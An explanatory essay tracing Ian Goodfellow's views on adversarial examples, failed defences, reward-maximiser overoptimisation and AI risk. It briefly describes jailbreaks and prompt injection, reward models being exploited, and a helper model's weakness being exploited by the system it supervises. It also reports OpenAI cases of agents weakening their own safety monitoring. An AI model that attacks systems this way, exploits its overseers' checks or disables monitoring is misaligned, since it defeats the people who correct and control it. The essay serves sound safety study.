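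In the KDnuggets article, Goodfellow called deep learning with adversarial training the most resistant technique he had studied. But the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, and it was tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that a model trained against fast one-step attacks usually failed against slower multi-step ones. In the abstract for a January 2017 talk at Stanford, Goodfellow described the defence as only "partially effective".

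### Why attack seemed easier than defence

Many defences worked by hiding the gradient from the attacker, a fault known as gradient masking. Goodfellow and Papernot explained it with a thought experiment. Suppose a model normally reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", and its owner makes it report only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the answer, so the attacker cannot tell how to alter the picture to fool the model. But the model still misclassifies the same pictures as before, and the attacker can find them by attacking a substitute model. Goodfellow and Papernot also found that adversarial training partly worked by hiding the gradient.

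They gave two deeper reasons for the attacker's advantage. Finding an adversarial example means solving a complicated optimisation problem, and researchers had no good theory of what the solutions look like, so they could not prove that a defence ruled them out. The defender also has to get every possible input right, because the attacker needs only one mistake. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images, while MNIST has 60,000 training examples.

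Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether defence was possible. In cryptography, the defender seems to have the advantage, because under reasonable assumptions a sender can encrypt a message that an attacker cannot read. Differential privacy, a way of limiting what a trained model can reveal about any one person, gives guarantees that hold even against attacks nobody has invented yet. In physical conflict, by contrast, it is much easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that can withstand one. They wrote that nobody knew which of these machine learning would resemble.

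They also argued that models need not all be equally vulnerable, despite a theorem that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible datasets. They said the theorem applies only if nothing is known about the problem, whereas researchers in this field assume that small changes don't alter the right answer.

### Goodfellow's second thoughts in 2018

In December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow hoped for more effective defences within a year. By June 2018, Goodfellow was disappointed. Most researchers were studying a game in which the attacker starts with a correctly classified picture and may change each pixel by a limited amount. He had hoped some simple idea would win this game and also protect models against other attacks. Instead, the best defences came from training models against the same attack used to test them, and they failed when the attacker followed different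 rules. One model that recognised handwritten digits had survived months of public testing, but researchers broke it by measuring the size of the changes differently. Even defences with mathematical proofs were secure only under the rules the proofs assumed.

He now called this game a toy, useful for basic research but "not a current, applied security problem". Its main attraction was convenience, since a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat and doesn't need a new label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, argued that anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply.

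He also put more emphasis on who moves first. A defender can train against a method the attacker has already committed to, and usually wins. But if the defender has to commit first, the attacker can study the defence and look for a way around it. Goodfellow considered this the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

He also changed his view of how defences affect ordinary accuracy. In the KDnuggets article, he had said that adversarial examples mattered partly because training on them made models more accurate on normal data. By 2018, the strongest defences usually made models less accurate on such data. He estimated that the best defence for ImageNet was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks, assuming that all errors were equally harmful. That estimate was uncertain because a better attack could further reduce the defended model's accuracy.

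### Robustness today

As of 2026, neither image classifiers nor language models reliably resist a determined attacker. Adversarial training remains a standard defence for image classifiers and has improved considerably. But it still tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and protects best against the kinds of image changes used in training.

Attacks on language models usually consist of text rather than small changes to pixels. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Developers train models on known attacks and add filters. These defences stop many simple attacks, but attackers who can study them and keep trying often succeed. Prompt injection is especially serious for models that act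 as agents, because a successful attack can make them send messages, change files or reveal private data.

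## AI risk and the future of AI in Goodfellow's public statements

No Quora answers by Goodfellow on AI risk, superintelligence or the future of AI have surfaced. However, in January 2017 he discussed AI's dangers and promise on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Conn interviewed him and Richard Mallah, the institute's director of AI projects, in *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah* (Conn, 2017).

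### Jobs, attacks and control

Conn asked whether any of the past year's advances worried them. Goodfellow said he was most concerned about employment. Automation seemed to him to be concentrating wealth, and he feared that automating millions of jobs would create very many losers and a few big winners. He hoped society would find a way to share the benefits but did not propose one.

Discussions of AI risk often distinguish misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is harm that someone causes deliberately, either with an AI system or by tricking one. An accident is harm that nobody intended, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Goodfellow's main worry is that software could replace large numbers of workers, which fits none of these categories because the software may do exactly what its owner wants.

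Goodfellow did discuss misuse, including oddly coloured glasses that defeated face recognition, and fake news. Spam filters work without understanding an email, using clues such as who sent it, and he thought social networks could similarly put warning labels on sites known for invented stories. He expected better policies and social habits to help a great deal without any advance in AI.

Goodfellow said little about accidents and only touched on loss of control. He said research on fooling and protecting models offered "a concrete path" to studying hard AI control problems, which he expected to become a much larger issue and thought probably interested the institute's listeners most. Mallah went further, saying that systems were becoming general quickly enough to raise the question of when developers should start using every available safety technique, although he didn't think that point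 had come. Goodfellow did not address this. His remark on control problems shows that he took them seriously, but not how likely or how close he thought a disaster was.

Goodfellow was hopeful about AI overall. He went into the field largely because he saw AI as a "meta-solution" that might solve problems too hard for people, and he looked forward to superhuman drug design. He also expected AI to become more democratic once models could learn from a few examples, since large companies would lose much of the advantage their data gave them. Language models can now learn many tasks from a few examples, but only after training on enormous amounts of text with computing power that few companies can afford.

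### The argument in OpenAI's blog post

A month after Goodfellow's remark about control problems, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) made it an explicit argument. The post lists six authors, including Goodfellow and Papernot, so Goodfellow shared the argument but may not have written it.

The argument takes up only two short paragraphs. People who study AI safety usually ask how to ensure that agents much more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms can behave in ways their designers did not intend, and researchers can work on them now. The argument assumes that safety means doing what the designers intend and that studying the failures of simple models will help with far more capable systems.

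Defining safety by the designers' intentions leaves out harm that the designers want or accept, including the job losses that worried Goodfellow most. He made a similar point in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), a talk at a December 2017 NIPS workshop on aligned AI, meaning AI that learns and respects human preferences. He noted that people's values differ and that some people have bad ones. But the post's argument depends only on the weaker claim that following the designers' intentions is an important part of safety, which few would dispute.

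There was good evidence that simple models already failed. Besides misclassified pictures, OpenAI cited agents that played video games. Changes too subtle for a person to notice could make an agent move its paddle down in Pong when it should have moved up, or make it worse at spotting enemies in Seaquest. However, someone had caused these failures on purpose, which is a different problem from a system failing on its own.

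By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Those two cases support the claim about unintended behaviour better than an altered photograph does, because no attacker was involved.

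The post gives no reason to think that lessons from simple models will carry over to advanced ones, but Goodfellow gave one in his December talk. That reason also answers the objection that an attacker is different from a system with the wrong goal.

### Accidents and reward maximisers

Eight months before the post, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had also looked for safety problems that researchers could study straight away. Combining AI safety with research that could start immediately was unusual at the time. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalled that speakers at White House symposia that summer had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

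Amodei and colleagues studied accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. It might also behave well in an office but dangerously in a factory, or fail to learn what people wanted because they had too little time to check its work. Nobody tricks the robot in any of these cases, so it isn't obvious that defending a classifier against attackers would help.

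Goodfellow's answer was that a system built to maximise a reward puts its own components under the same pressure as an attacker would. Suppose an agent learns a model of what people want and uses it to score its options. For each option x,

estimated reward(x) = true reward(x) + error(x)

The agent looks for the option with the highest estimated reward. This search favours options that are really good, but also options whose reward is greatly overestimated. As a side effect, the agent finds the kind of large errors that an attacker looks for deliberately.

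For example, an agent might use a model to choose among a million plans. The model scores 999,900 of them correctly, none higher than 0.99, but gives the other 100, which are harmful, a perfect score of 1. Choosing at random would select a harmful plan about once in 10,000 tries, but choosing the highest score selects one every time, even though the model is 99.99% accurate.

Goodfellow treated image recognition as a small example of the same problem, because a classifier learns people's preferences about how to label pictures. A program that alters a picture to raise its "airplane" score is maximising the model's estimate that people would call it an aeroplane, and can produce an adversarial example.

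He also considered two ways to make such a system safer. The first was for the system to imitate things people have liked before instead of maximising their approval. This is easier, but he did not find it a satisfying safety mechanism. Imitation can also reproduce unwanted features of the training data. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) describes a GAN trained on pictures of cats that learned to add floating symbols because its training data included captioned cat memes. The second was for the system to hold back when it was unsure. But models are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they classify correctly, so this safeguard could fail when people most needed it.

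Later work supports his point about reward maximisers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a learned model of human preferences. Beyond a certain point, the scores this model gave kept rising while the quality of the outputs fell. The experiment was partly artificial because it measured quality with a larger model in place of human judgement, but the failure occurred without an attacker.

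Still, making the model robust removes only the error in the estimate. If the designers choose the wrong goal, such as a room in which the robot sees no mess, a perfectly robust system will pursue that goal more reliably. Many of the accidents described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would remain. Goodfellow claimed only that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety will "probably need to solve" adversarial robustness first. He wasn't sure that alignment was the best route to safety. He thought human preferences were harder to capture than simple principles such as keeping a system's impact low or its actions reversible, and he noted that people cooperate without fully sharing each other's values.

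### Do small changes to pictures matter?

Another objection is that a tiny change to a picture is not a realistic threat. OpenAI warned in its post that an attacker could use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. A year later, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which Goodfellow co-wrote, pointed out that an attacker could simply cover the sign or knock it over. Signs also fall down by themselves, so a safe car has to cope with fallen signs anyway.

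Goodfellow had already accepted much of this objection. His December slides called small, bounded changes to each input "not the real problem". For alignment, he wanted researchers to study the inputs that a reward-maximising system would actually reach. This saves his argument from the objection, but the panda and most of the other experiments behind it didn't test such inputs. He also presented two new defences in the talk. Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke one of them, a way of encoding pixels called thermometer coding, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

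Evidence from Go suggests that skill alone doesn't remove the weaknesses found in simple systems, though advanced systems may still turn out not to share them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, in more than 97% of games. The opponent was not good at Go in general and won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. This shows that the problem can persist in a superhuman system, but not that a defence developed for image classifiers would work there.

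*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, distinguishes the main AI system from the helper systems that developers use to align it. A weakness in a helper is more worrying, because the main system may learn to exploit it and end up badly aligned. An aligned main system that attackers can fool need not be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself and fix the fault, but even superintelligent systems may never be robust. FAR AI subjectively rated every alignment approach it considered as carrying some risk that the main system would exploit a helper.

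On this view, adversarial examples matter most for safety when the vulnerable model judges or supervises another model. Goodfellow made a similar point about reward maximisers, and it is a better reason to study robustness than the general observation that simple models behave unexpectedly.

### Fakes and general intelligence

By February 2018 Goodfellow was leading a Google team working on machine learning security. He told MIT Technology Review that technologists in earlier waves of innovation had treated security and privacy as an afterthought, which gave criminals a long lead. He said AI was "already beyond the start", but he hoped for significant advances in security before it went too far.

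Goodfellow did not expect a purely technical solution to fake pictures and videos, which his invention, GANs, had made easier to produce. He suggested teaching children critical thinking through speech and debate classes, where they learn how people construct misleading claims. In a 2019 podcast interview, Fridman's *Ian Goodfellow*, he put more hope in technology, suggesting that phones could cryptographically sign the pictures they took so that people could check where a picture came from. He still doubted that anyone would ever be able to tell for certain from the pixels whether a picture was real, and warned that a fake that got past a good detector would be more believable than if there were no detector. He worried more about the next few years than about twenty years ahead, when he thought most people would know not to trust a video without some proof of its origin.

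His view of adversarial examples had also changed. He told Fridman that he had first seen them as evidence of a big problem with machine learning, but now saw them more as a "security liability" that did not necessarily show anything uniquely wrong with machines compared with humans. On this view, they are weaker evidence about how advanced AI will behave, but no less useful to an attacker. He still considered resistance to attack one of the most important problems researchers could solve. He was most concerned about uses of AI that nobody had thought of yet, which he compared to the many unforeseen uses of phones. He feared that outsiders would make these future systems do what the outsiders wanted instead of what the owners wanted, but he did not discuss systems escaping human control.

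Goodfellow was optimistic about how far more computing power and more varied data could take AI toward human level, even with algorithms not very different from those of 2019, and that view has held up well. He also thought that training on fixed data sets would not be enough, and that an agent would need to interact with many environments over its lifetime. Language models have since improved greatly by learning mainly from a fixed collection of text, although developers now also train them by letting them act and rewarding good results. He said he would be impressed by a system that, given only a description of a standard image recognition task, found the data, prepared it and trained a classifier without engineers setting up each step, which AI agents can now do.

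### The extinction statement and after

In May 2023 Goodfellow signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatory list gives his position as principal scientist at Google DeepMind.

Extinction is a much graver concern than the ones he emphasised in 2017. But the statement gives no probability and does not specify whether the danger comes from misuse, accidents or loss of control, so it is unclear which of these concerned him when he signed. He also may not have changed his mind, since he had already expected control problems to grow.

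In November 2025 he told Bauman that AI would keep growing in capability and importance. He considered the disappointing reception of GPT-5 a minor setback compared with the progress since the 1990s, though some people saw it as a sign that progress was slowing. He did not think AI agents had enough personhood to be autonomous artists, because they had no independent life to communicate to others. In 2019 he had been more cautious about consciousness, saying he knew of no experiment that could show whether an advanced AI system had experiences. The written version of the Bauman interview does not cover AI risk, and no later statement by Goodfellow on extinction has been found.
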